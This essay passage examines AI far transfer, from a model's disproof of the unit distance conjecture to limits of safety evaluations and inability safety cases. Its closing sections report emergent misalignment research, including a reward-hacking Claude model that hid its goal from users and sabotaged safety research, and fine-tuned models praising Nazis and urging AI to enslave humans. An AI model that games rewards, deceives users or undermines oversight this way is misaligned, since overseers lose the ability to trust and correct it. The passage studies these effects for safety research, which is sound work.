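Melanie Matchett Wood, another author of the companion paper, makes a similar point about people. She believes that if people with the nine authors' kind of expertise had been assembled a month earlier to find a counterexample, and had spent as long on it as the nine spent studying the model's solution, they would have found one. She may well be right, though nobody can now test it. But her group would have had two large hints, because its members would have been told to look for a counterexample and chosen for their knowledge of number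 theory. Wood says that without the model's proof there was no particular reason to form such a group.

The model's reasoning trace, the text it wrote while working, gives some evidence of how it found the direction. According to the number theorist Arul Shankar, the model spent a large majority of the trace trying to build a counterexample. It moved quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial idea. Shankar credits some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a tendency to attempt constructions.

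In one passage of the trace, the model notes that the best arrangements might involve algebraic numbers of enormous degree, treats this as a possible source of counterexamples, and concludes that "Number fields deserve a closer look." This reason comes from the structure of the problem, so the model doesn't seem to have been choosing fields of study at random. It also had no prompt of the kind that Shen and colleagues needed to get models to look beyond a few familiar fields.

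We can't tell from the trace how much of the search was insight and how much was persistence. OpenAI published only an abridged version, and Gowers points out that a lot of further computation may lie behind each written step. The trace is also poor evidence about where the ideas came from. Wood notes that the model's paper does not properly cite closely related earlier work. That would suggest independent discovery by a human author, but not by a model, which has in some sense read all the earlier work.

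The new connection helped with at least one other problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that four mathematicians, including Bloom, used related techniques to disprove a version of Erdős's sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Sawin found serious obstacles to using the method on two problems more closely related to the original. In the distinct distances problem, for example, a small prime *p* improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/*p*, which is too little to offset the losses from using a larger field.

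### One success out of how many?

After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of computing. According to Understanding AI's reading of the company's chart, the internal model succeeded about half the time with the largest budget. Its success on this problem was therefore not a fluke, although the problem was singled out because the model had already solved it. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes results like this one as existence proofs, which establish that AI can make a highly significant contribution but not how often it does.

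Attempts on whole lists of problems give a better idea of the success rate. Quanta Magazine reports two such attempts. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind tested 700 conjectures, solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May, a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars per problem.

OpenAI made a much larger attempt in October, when it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. A complete computer-checkable proof accompanied 42%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

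| Attempt | Problems tried | Problems with results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind-led team, January 2026 | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 | 9 solutions | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, full solutions | About 4,000 | About 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October 2026, any progress | About 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

The rows are not a clean measure of progress, because the lists differ in difficulty and DeepMind's agent tried only problems already written in formal logic. The number of attempts per problem also matters. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's results came from one prompt to one agent, and Leech and colleagues estimate that each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 on average. However, the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten problems.

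Gowers was relieved that the May result was a counterexample, since he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. The October results make that less reassuring, because only 78 of the 372 (21%) are counterexamples and most of the others are proofs of general statements. Gowers had also bet in May that progress would not stall.

These totals don't show how many of the results crossed fields. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August, covers problems in areas as different as coding theory, group theory and lattice cryptography. But a model can solve each problem with methods from that problem's own field, so a wide range of topics is evidence of broad knowledge rather than far transfer.

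Two of the most important October results suggest that a major advance does not require a distant source. One proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues note that the proof's stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible. The other result concerns whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It connects number theory with the theory of computation, but the question already belonged to both fields.

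To count the results that cross fields, experts would have to compare the main technique in each manuscript with the techniques normally used on that problem. They would also need to know whether the prompt suggested the technique, and OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. The October release shows that AI now solves open problems in large numbers, but it doesn't show how many of the solutions relied on far transfer.

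### Research tasks without a proof to check

Results outside mathematics have been less impressive. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group. On every task, all six fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work.

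A model can reuse existing ideas and still achieve far transfer. The unit distance proof consists almost entirely of existing ideas, and its originality came from where the model applied them. A model falls short when it reuses the ideas that everyone in the field already has, or settles for the first one that fits. Epoch's tasks did not test analogy, so the result is more a warning about how models approach research by default than a measure of what they can transfer.

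In a second Epoch study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) set leading models a task closer to invention. The models had to discover a new machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper they had not seen. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. This early version of the test relied on one human technique, and the comparison favours people because it uses a success that researchers had already published and leaves out their failed attempts.

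The difference may come from how easily a model can tell whether an idea is working. In mathematics it can check each step of an argument and drop a bad idea with little effort, whereas a machine-learning idea needs an expensive experiment and a research plan may have no definite test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, raises a related possibility in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026), that the October system exploits automatic proof checking and has no ability in domains without it. He also complained that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its procedure.

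The May result counts somewhat against the strongest version of that view, since OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose, with no special system for searching through proofs. But the problem was still mathematical, with a precise statement and a proof that experts could verify. The result does not show how often a model would find and pursue an equally distant idea where nothing confirms that its approach is correct.

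## Whether far transfer makes plans harder to foresee

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture surprised mathematicians who knew the problem well. A model that found an equally unexpected way to cause harm might surprise the people who test models for dangerous abilities. The argument for this worry has five steps:

1. Many safety evaluations test routes to harm that experts have listed in advance. A route is the sequence of steps by which a model reaches an outcome, as distinct from the outcome itself.
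2. A model that transfers widely can build new routes by combining methods from distant fields.
3. Each expert knows only a few fields well, so even a good team will foresee only some of the combinations.
4. The list therefore leaves out routes that are open to the model.
5. A model may fail every test on the list and still be able to cause the harm.

The second and fifth steps are the most doubtful. The unit distance result shows that a model can make a distant connection by itself, but the models in Shen and colleagues' study kept drawing on the same few fields until a prompt made them spell out the structure of the problem. A model that fails on every listed route may lack skills that the unlisted routes also require.

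### Counting the combinations

Suppose that 50 fields could contribute to some harm and that a team of experts knows 10 of them. The team's coverage falls quickly as routes draw on more fields:

| Fields in the route | Possible combinations | Combinations the team knows | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Two | 1,225 | 45 | 3.7% |
| Three | 19,600 | 120 | 0.6% |

To know half of the pairs, the team would have to know 36 of the 50 fields.

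These figures don't measure danger, mainly because most pairs of fields don't lead to a workable route. If 1 pair in 100 did, there would be about 12 such routes, and the team would probably know both fields for at most one of them. If only 1 pair in 10,000 did, there would be about a 12% chance that any such route existed. The team knows both fields in 3.7% of the pairs in either case, so an evaluator can't judge the danger from that percentage alone.

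Useful pairs probably also cluster in the fields that a sensible team would choose first. People testing for cyberattacks will include specialists in networks and cryptography before they include a botanist, so they should know both fields in far more than 3.7% of the pairs that matter. Knowing one field of a pair may sometimes be enough to foresee a plan, and the team knows at least one field in 445 of the 1,225 pairs, or 36%.

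The count also overstates how many combinations the experts would notice, because it assumes that anyone who knows two fields will see how to combine them. Gick and Holyoak's students had just memorised the fortress story, and most still did not think of using it. Ten specialists who rarely talk to one another could miss most of their 45 pairs. A model may likewise have read about all 50 fields without ever connecting them.

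### Predicting the win but not the moves

The more general idea behind the argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on AI risk. He named it Vingean uncertainty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about minds greater than his own. An editor who rejected one of Vinge's attempts told him that nobody else could write the story either.

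Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on a reference site to which Yudkowsky contributed, uses the term for having less confidence about a system's actions and more confidence about the result. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. People who write a superhuman chess program therefore give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out. But they still know that it will try to win, and the stronger it gets, the surer they can be that it will succeed.

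A thought experiment shows that predicting a chess player's moves is separate from predicting the result of the game. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to each legal move. A second player, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. Your predictions about the next move are identical for both players, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably seen something good that you missed, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

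An evaluator who sees a capable model take a strange step should therefore hesitate to call it a mistake. But language models are seldom as reliable as Deep Blue, and the ARC-AGI-3 recordings from May 2026 contain many strange moves by leading models that were mistakes. The chess example also depends on a known goal. The task supplies one in a test, but in ordinary use an evaluator may not know what a user will ask for.

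Far transfer fits better with a related idea from Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, which describes agents whose strategies people can't anticipate. Greater intelligence is one possible reason, but an agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them if it searches a part of the problem that they find hard to search. A model could therefore surprise its evaluators just by knowing more fields than they do, even if each of them is better than the model in their own field.

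*Strong uncontainability* defines a more extreme case, in which people would not expect a strategy to work even after someone described it to them exactly, unless they also learned further facts. For example, someone from the 10th century who wanted to cool a house might think of diverting a stream through the living room, but could not have thought of an air conditioner. A blueprint would not have helped, because they did not know how pressure relates to temperature.

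Specialists could follow the unit distance proof and soon improved it, so mathematicians as a whole were not in the medieval position. But whether a strategy is recognisable depends on who is looking, and a safety team with no number theorist would have been closer to that position. If a route combines two human fields, someone who knows both should be able to understand it. The team can therefore call in an expert, but only after somebody has noticed the route.

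How easily a plan can surprise people depends heavily on the domain. Nobody can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses, because people already know the best play. *Strong uncontainability* gives chemistry as a larger example, since we know its rules well enough to be sure that no chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Human psychology is at the other extreme, because there are many ways to influence people that we understand poorly. *Real is rich* points out that even a real chess game has more options than the rules suggest, since a player could bribe the referee or switch the pieces while the opponent looks away.

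The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats unpredictability as one of several impossibility results about AI and relates it to Rice's theorem. The theorem shows that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour. People can still test a particular model or prove things about it, so the theorem is little help in judging how much an evaluation has missed.

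### Safety cases built on a list

The argument applies most directly to inability safety cases. A safety case, already used in the nuclear, aviation and railway industries, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. An inability safety case argues that a model could not cause serious harm even if it tried and nothing stopped it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one that divides this claim into capability red lines and offers evidence that the model crosses none of them.

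Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out a detailed version for cyberattacks. It gets from the overall claim to test results in four steps:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk |
| Risk model (an attacker, a method and a target) | A non-expert uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure |
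| Proxy tasks | Exercises in finding vulnerable code and exploiting it |
| Evaluation | With the model's help, the non-expert still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice |

Each step depends on a further claim. The developer has to justify the choice of risk models, and show that the exercises are good stand-ins for real attacks and that the testers drew out the model's full ability.

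Goemans and colleagues divide cyberattacks into conventional ones, which resemble past attacks, and novel ones, for which "it may not be possible to foresee the relevant risk models". Their proxy tasks cover only conventional attacks. For novel ones, the developer has to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and be able to take the model offline quickly. An attack based on a distant analogy would probably count as novel, so the safety case would rely on the developer noticing it after release.

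Goemans and colleagues also describe how this could fail. Harm might happen faster than the developer can respond, and the developer would have strong incentives not to withdraw a profitable product. If the model's weights are public, other people can copy it, so the developer can't stop its use by taking it offline. As of November 2024, no language model had led to a novel kind of cyberattack, and they considered it speculative whether a future one would.

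A list can also mislead evaluators about a harm it includes. Evaluators may fine-tune a model on demonstrations of a task to check that it isn't hiding the ability to do it. Goemans and colleagues note that a model might be unable to learn the demonstrated method but still succeed with a strategy the evaluators did not think of. The evaluators would then wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

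They defend the list mainly by starting with the easiest risk models, those that require the least sophisticated skills. If a model can't help with these, it is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is a strong reply, because an attack that combines two fields usually requires competence in both. For example, a model that can't find a textbook flaw in a practice file is unlikely to invent a new class of attack by borrowing from biology.

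The reply holds only if what is easy for people is also easy for models, which is often false. GPT-4o, for example, did worse than young schoolchildren on letter puzzles written in symbols, although it could write working programs. An unusual route that people find hard might be easy for a model that has read about both fields.

In cybersecurity, the more immediate problem is that leading models no longer fail the tests. Goemans and colleagues suggested taking exercises from Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best score on Cybench rose from 35% to 82% during 2025. A developer can hardly use those exercises to argue that a model with such a high score lacks the ability, and would have to argue instead that safeguards will stop the model or that it will reliably behave well. The foreseeability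 argument also applies to safeguards that work by recognising known methods of attack.

### Testing for the outcome

The simplest reply is that evaluators don't need to foresee a route if they can test for the outcome. Designers of cybersecurity exercises commonly hide a string of characters, called a flag, in a computer system, and the model passes if it finds the flag. A model that gets in through a flaw nobody knew about gets the same score as one that uses the intended flaw. Far transfer would therefore raise the model's score and make the danger more visible. The testers can then read the record to learn what the model did and add the new route to their list.

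This reply answers much of the argument, but only for routes that exist inside the test. A simulated company network may have no employees to deceive, no suppliers to compromise and no machinery to interfere with. Capturing a flag shows that a model can do something, but failing to capture one shows only that it did not succeed with the options the test offered. This matters for an inability safety case, which depends on failures as evidence.

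Evaluators also can't directly test some outcomes, such as whether a model can help build a working biological weapon. They have to divide the process into stages and test harmless substitutes for some of them. This again tests a particular route, so it would miss a model's ability to skip a stage or replace it with a method from another field.

Rare successes are a third difficulty. Suppose that a model thinks of an unusual route in 1 of every 100 attempts. The chance that testers see it depends on how often they run the test:

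| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

The route would usually not appear in ten attempts, but thousands of users would come across it often. A user could also supply the missing idea. For example, a small hint from Xiao Ma led GPT-5.5 to disprove the unit distance conjecture.

### Predicting success from a task's demands

Evaluators can't test every task, so it would help to know in advance which ones a model can do. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) developed a method for predicting this from what a new task demands of the solver, rather than from whether it resembles an old one.

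The researchers wrote 18 scales for rating the demands of a question, each running from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks on every scale, and its ratings agreed closely with a consensus of five people. The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and defined a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time.

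For example, a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logical reasoning and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires only levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, and the model solved 90.5% of the set. The hard version of OlymMATH requires levels of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solved 13.3%. Both benchmarks are described as tests of mathematical reasoning, so the label alone would not have predicted the difference.

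To predict individual answers, the researchers trained a simple program on the demand ratings, along with a measure of how easy each question is to guess. They compared it with a Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions and with another program that used a numerical summary of the words. The scores below are averages across the 15 models, with more weight for the stronger ones. A score is the chance that the predictor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

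| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings held up best on unfamiliar material. On the unfamiliar benchmarks, the predicted probabilities differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. This is good evidence that performance on new tasks can be foreseen at least in part.

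The results for individual models are less reassuring. In the preprint with the same title, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) report a score on unfamiliar benchmarks of 0.83 for GPT-4o but only 0.71 for o1, an early reasoning model. On familiar tasks the two scores were almost equal, at 0.88 and 0.85. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones. Leading models now work through problems as o1 did, so o1's score is probably the better guide to how well the method would work on them unless harder questions are added.

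Hard questions are still scarce. None of the 19,535 questions in the test set of *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reaches level 5 on any scale. A predictor trained on such questions has to extrapolate to the tasks that matter most for safety. In a 2026 note, the ADeLe Team, which develops Zhou and colleagues' method, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since the first version.

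Other researchers have extended this kind of prediction to agents, which act in a computer environment instead of answering a single question. On all four coding benchmarks in *Agent psychometrics* (2026), predictors based on features of the task outperformed a guess based on each agent's average success rate. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) covers 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including cybersecurity tasks, and 497 combinations of models and supporting software. It estimates a task's difficulty from its description and other information available before any agent attempts it.

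Far transfer poses a problem for these methods because a task's demands can depend on how it is solved. In *Agent psychometrics*, the information about each task includes a reference solution, which is code known to fix the problem. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but there is no reference solution for an approach nobody has thought of. A rater who imagines the usual approach may rate a task as very demanding, while a model that recognises a familiar structure from another field may find it easier than the rater expected. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

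### The forecasting record

Demand-based prediction applies only to a model that already exists, because researchers first have to run the model on a set of questions. Developers and governments also have to plan for models that don't exist yet, and those predictions have been less accurate. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated progress most.

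Todd expected faster progress than most people did, but he still greatly underestimated it. In August 2025 he estimated that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted that models would score 23% on a competitive programming test by the end of 2026, and they reached 53% a year early. His forecast of the length of tasks that models can complete reliably was more accurate.

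He gives several reasons for the errors. In early 2025 he could not tell whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure between the faster and slower trends. He also underrated how quickly scores rise in the middle of a test's range. On the scale where progress is steady, going from 10% to 20% is the same size step as going from 2% to 4%.

A third reason, which bears more directly on far transfer, is that Todd had expected a larger gap between solving difficult problems with known answers and having new insights. He gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by the end of 2027. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when this would happen was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, although formally validating the result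 could take several years.

The record is not uniformly bad. Epoch AI examined predictions for 2025 by 421 people, most of them early in their careers and expecting rapid progress:

| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |

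This group's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was almost exactly right. It was also higher than Todd's later forecast for the end of 2026, so a good forecast was evidently possible. But the group's largest error was on cybersecurity, the test in the table most relevant to safety.

The group also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. One event is weak evidence against a 30% forecast. Many of the forecasters argued that models would struggle to invent truly novel threats, and Epoch AI knows of no evidence that they were wrong. But they underestimated how much a model could help a person with little training, even without finding a new route to a weapon.

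Most of the other misses are similar. We cannot tell from a high score on FrontierMath how a model solved the problems, and most of Todd's explanations are about the speed of a trend. The forecasting record is therefore a good reason to doubt confident predictions about future models, but little of it supports the claim that far transfer makes those models unpredictable. The mathematics forecasts come closest to supporting it, because people expected original results to take much longer, but many of the new results may have used methods from the problem's own field.

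### Ability, outcome and route

"Unpredictable" can refer to three different things, and far transfer does not affect them equally:

| What an evaluator might foresee | Typical question | Effect of far transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Level of ability | How hard a task can the model do? | Small for most tasks, larger where one borrowed idea makes a hard task easy |
| Outcome | Will the model get into this network? | Small if the test contains the important routes, larger if it leaves them out |
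| Route | Which steps will the model take? | Large, because the steps may come from a field the evaluator does not know |

The route a model will take through a task is the hardest part to foresee, and demand-based prediction does not cover it. Two models with the same chance of success might approach a task in completely different ways. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues for measuring models' propensities, or what they tend to do, as well as what they can do. Propensities may help predict which kinds of route a model is more likely to take, but a general tendency is not enough to predict the sequence of steps.

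How much it matters whether plans can be foreseen depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model may need to know only the outcome. If the model breaks into a well-defended test network, the company has reason to hold it back, even if nobody predicted how it would get in. Someone defending a real network also needs some idea of how the model would attack. Similarly, someone who is sure that Deep Blue will win a chess game knows not to bet against it, but may not know which moves to defend against.

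Some defences work even if nobody has predicted how an attack would happen. Removing a model's network access blocks every attack that needs the network, as long as the barrier holds. A monitor that searches for known attack patterns depends much more on which attacks people have already thought of. Evaluators can lengthen its list of patterns by giving models the kind of analogy prompt that Shen and colleagues used, but they would still need people who could tell which suggestions would work.

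## Narrow training that changes behaviour elsewhere

The experiments so far showed the transfer of a solution or a way of working, such as the general's plan or the habit of checking a guess. A disposition, or tendency to behave in a certain way, can also transfer, and the model may gain no new ability when it does. For example, training in another domain can make a model more likely to write harmful advice that it was already able to write.

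An evaluator who tests a model only in the domain it was fine-tuned on can miss changes in its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model to write code and then tests only its code. The tests may catch coding mistakes, but they can't reveal that the model has also started to give dangerous medical advice. A test of medical knowledge might not reveal it either, because the model can still answer the questions correctly.

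### Insecure code and unrelated questions

The best-known example is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow, seemingly unrelated task. Its discoverers first described it in February 2025. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report the original experiment and later ones in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*.

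*Emergent Misalignment* fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each one, a user asked for ordinary help and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It praised Nazis, said that AI should enslave humans, and suggested that a user who was tired of her husband hire a hitman.

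On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 50% for a fine-tuned version of GPT-4.1, a newer model. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated how well each answer fitted human values on a scale from 0 to 100. After excluding incoherent answers, the researchers counted those rated below 30 as misaligned.

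The controls narrow down the cause:

| Fine-tuning data | Effect on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user did not ask for | Many harmful answers |
| Secure code | No similar effect |
| The same insecure code, requested for a reason such as a security class | No similar effect |
| Answers that comply with harmful requests | No similar effect, though the model complies with more harmful requests |

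The third row is the most informative because the code is identical and only the user's request differs, so insecure code alone does not cause the change. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the answers seem to show is what matters. In the published reviews (*Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*), a referee offered a simpler explanation. Mentioning a class may be a strong cue that the request is harmless, and this cue may outweigh everything else without the model detecting any deception in the other dataset.

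Other narrow datasets have similar effects. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, used bad medical, financial and sports advice, and up to 40% of the resulting models' answers were misaligned. A critical comment on their post points out that most of the test questions also ask for advice, so this may be transfer between topics within one domain. On this view, misalignment crosses from code to advice only weakly. That seems right for smaller models but not for GPT-4.1, according to figures from another follow-up that Betley and colleagues gave the referees:

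| Trained on | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | – | 48% |

In GPT-4.1, training on code did as much damage as training on advice.

All these rates depend on the questions and the scoring. One referee noted that misalignment was much lower on the team's 48 further preregistered questions, at about 3% or less for every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1's misalignment rate on these questions was much higher. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* describes a small model that appeared misaligned after training on ordinary, harmless data. Its authors read the answers and found that the usual scoring had counted several kinds of response as misaligned that did not show a broad change.

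### How surprised were the experts?

Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, without revealing that it already had the real results. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostile statements about humans.

This is unusually direct evidence about foresight, because people who already know a result tend to think they would have predicted it. The respondents also had an easier task than an evaluator does, because the possible results had already been written down for them. An evaluator would have had to think of asking a coding model whom it would invite to dinner.

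The survey shows that experts can miss an effect like this, but it can't support a precise estimate of how often they do. Owain Evans, who supervised the research, calls it "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. Its surprise ratings also can't be converted into probabilities, because someone who gave the result a 10% chance and someone who gave it one in a thousand might both call it highly surprising. And the team asked about a result that had already surprised its own members.

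In a supplement to the article, Betley and colleagues also say they know of nobody who had predicted this behaviour. One referee called the jump from insecure code to hostility towards humans "very surprising". A second referee was not surprised, because earlier researchers had shown that a single internal direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests, so narrow training could plausibly switch off refusals everywhere. Betley and colleagues answered that their model gave harmful replies to harmless questions, which is different from failing to refuse. The fourth row of the controls supports this answer. Unlike the people in the survey, the second referee also knew the result before judging whether it was surprising.

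GPT-4o-mini showed almost no misalignment after training on the same code, so tests on weaker models would have given little warning. Evans suspects that weaker models don't fully understand why it is wrong to give an inexperienced user code with a hidden flaw, though he says this explains only part of the difference.

### Learning to cheat

The insecure code was an artificial dataset, but researchers at Anthropic later found a similar effect in conditions close to their normal training. As Evans describes the study, they used reinforcement learning to train a Claude model on coding tasks, some of which it could score highly on by cheating. As it learned to cheat, it also began behaving badly in ways unrelated to coding. When a user asked about its goals, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to maximise reward, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the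 researchers let it work on the code for a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the research.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) also reports that standard safety training made this model behave well in chat, but it remained misaligned when working as an agent, so an evaluator who tested it only in conversation would have passed it. According to Betley and colleagues' reply to the referees, OpenAI researchers found that their models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight after learning to cheat on real coding tasks, but not broadly misaligned.

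Evans also describes an accidental case from 2026. AI companies keep internal models without the usual refusals to measure what a model could do for a malicious user. Some of Anthropic's had mildly malicious tendencies of their own, which the company had not intended. This is a problem for safety evaluations, which rely on these models. It also seems at odds with the control in which models trained to comply with harmful requests showed no broad change. The newer models may differ from those in ability or in how Anthropic trained them, but the comparison doesn't show which difference matters.

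Few studies have tested the leading models of late 2026. Outside researchers can run these experiments only on models they can fine-tune, so most studies use open models or closed models no newer than GPT-4.1.

### Training contexts that prevent it, or seem to

Changing what the bad behaviour appears to mean can prevent the effect. GPT-4o did not show it when the user requests in the training data said the insecure code was for a class. In the Anthropic study, the broader misalignment disappeared when the researchers also trained the model on documents that broke the link between cheating and being bad in general. A related method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that presents the bad behaviour as acceptable in that setting.

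Good training examples can also limit misalignment. OpenAI researchers found that insecure code caused misalignment only when it made up at least 75% of the training examples, though 25% was enough for bad medical advice. Briefly training the model on good examples afterwards also reduced the misalignment.

But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that mixing in good data, training on good data afterwards and inoculation prompting can each leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In one case that Evans describes, the training data consisted of recipes, and only those with fish or seafood were harmful. The resulting model gave sensible advice when asked how to make money quickly, but suggested stealing cargo from ships when asked how to do so in the maritime industry.

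Few evaluators would think to give their test questions a nautical theme. Evans recommends testing in a very wide range of situations, because methods that look inside a model don't yet work well enough to replace such testing. Betley and colleagues found that asking for answers as Python code raised the misalignment rate, even in models that had seemed unaffected by the ordinary questions. An evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can therefore start with questions that resemble that data.

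### Analogy or a change of character?

Analogy seems to explain only some of this behaviour. A model transferring by analogy would take a relation from its training data and apply it elsewhere. In the insecure code, an assistant gives a trusting user something harmful without saying so. Subtly dangerous medical advice has the same structure, with a patient in place of the programmer. But a model that openly praises Nazis is not hiding anything. Betley and colleagues also found misalignment after training on sequences of numbers with bad associations, such as 666, where there is no victim.

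Evans favours an explanation in terms of personas, the characters that a model can play. A model learns about many characters from its initial training data, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default. Each new training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a character after training is proportional to

P(character) × P(examples | character).

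Here is how this works with invented figures, after three examples of unrequested insecure code:

| Character | Probability before | Chance of writing each example | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 50% | 90.8% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 50% | 9.1% |

The two malicious characters explain the code equally well, so the broadly malicious one is still ten times as likely as the other, just as it was before the examples. Evans argues that stories and other writing contain many generally bad people but very few who are ethical except when writing Python.

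The same calculation accounts for two of the other findings. If a user asks for the flaw to use in a class, a helpful character would write it too, so the probabilities hardly change. Suppose instead that the training data also includes ten good answers to medical questions, and that the broadly malicious character would give each one only half the time. The probability of the character who is malicious only in code then rises to about 98%, which resembles the misalignment confined to seafood. This fits Evans's suggestion in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), that nothing in the original training data kept the model behaving well outside coding.

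The sum also wrongly predicts that almost nothing of the helpful character will remain after 6,000 examples, but GPT-4o still gave acceptable answers about 80% of the time. Evans describes the result as a mixture of the old persona and several bad ones. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) points out that the persona explanation does not predict how coherent the new character will be.

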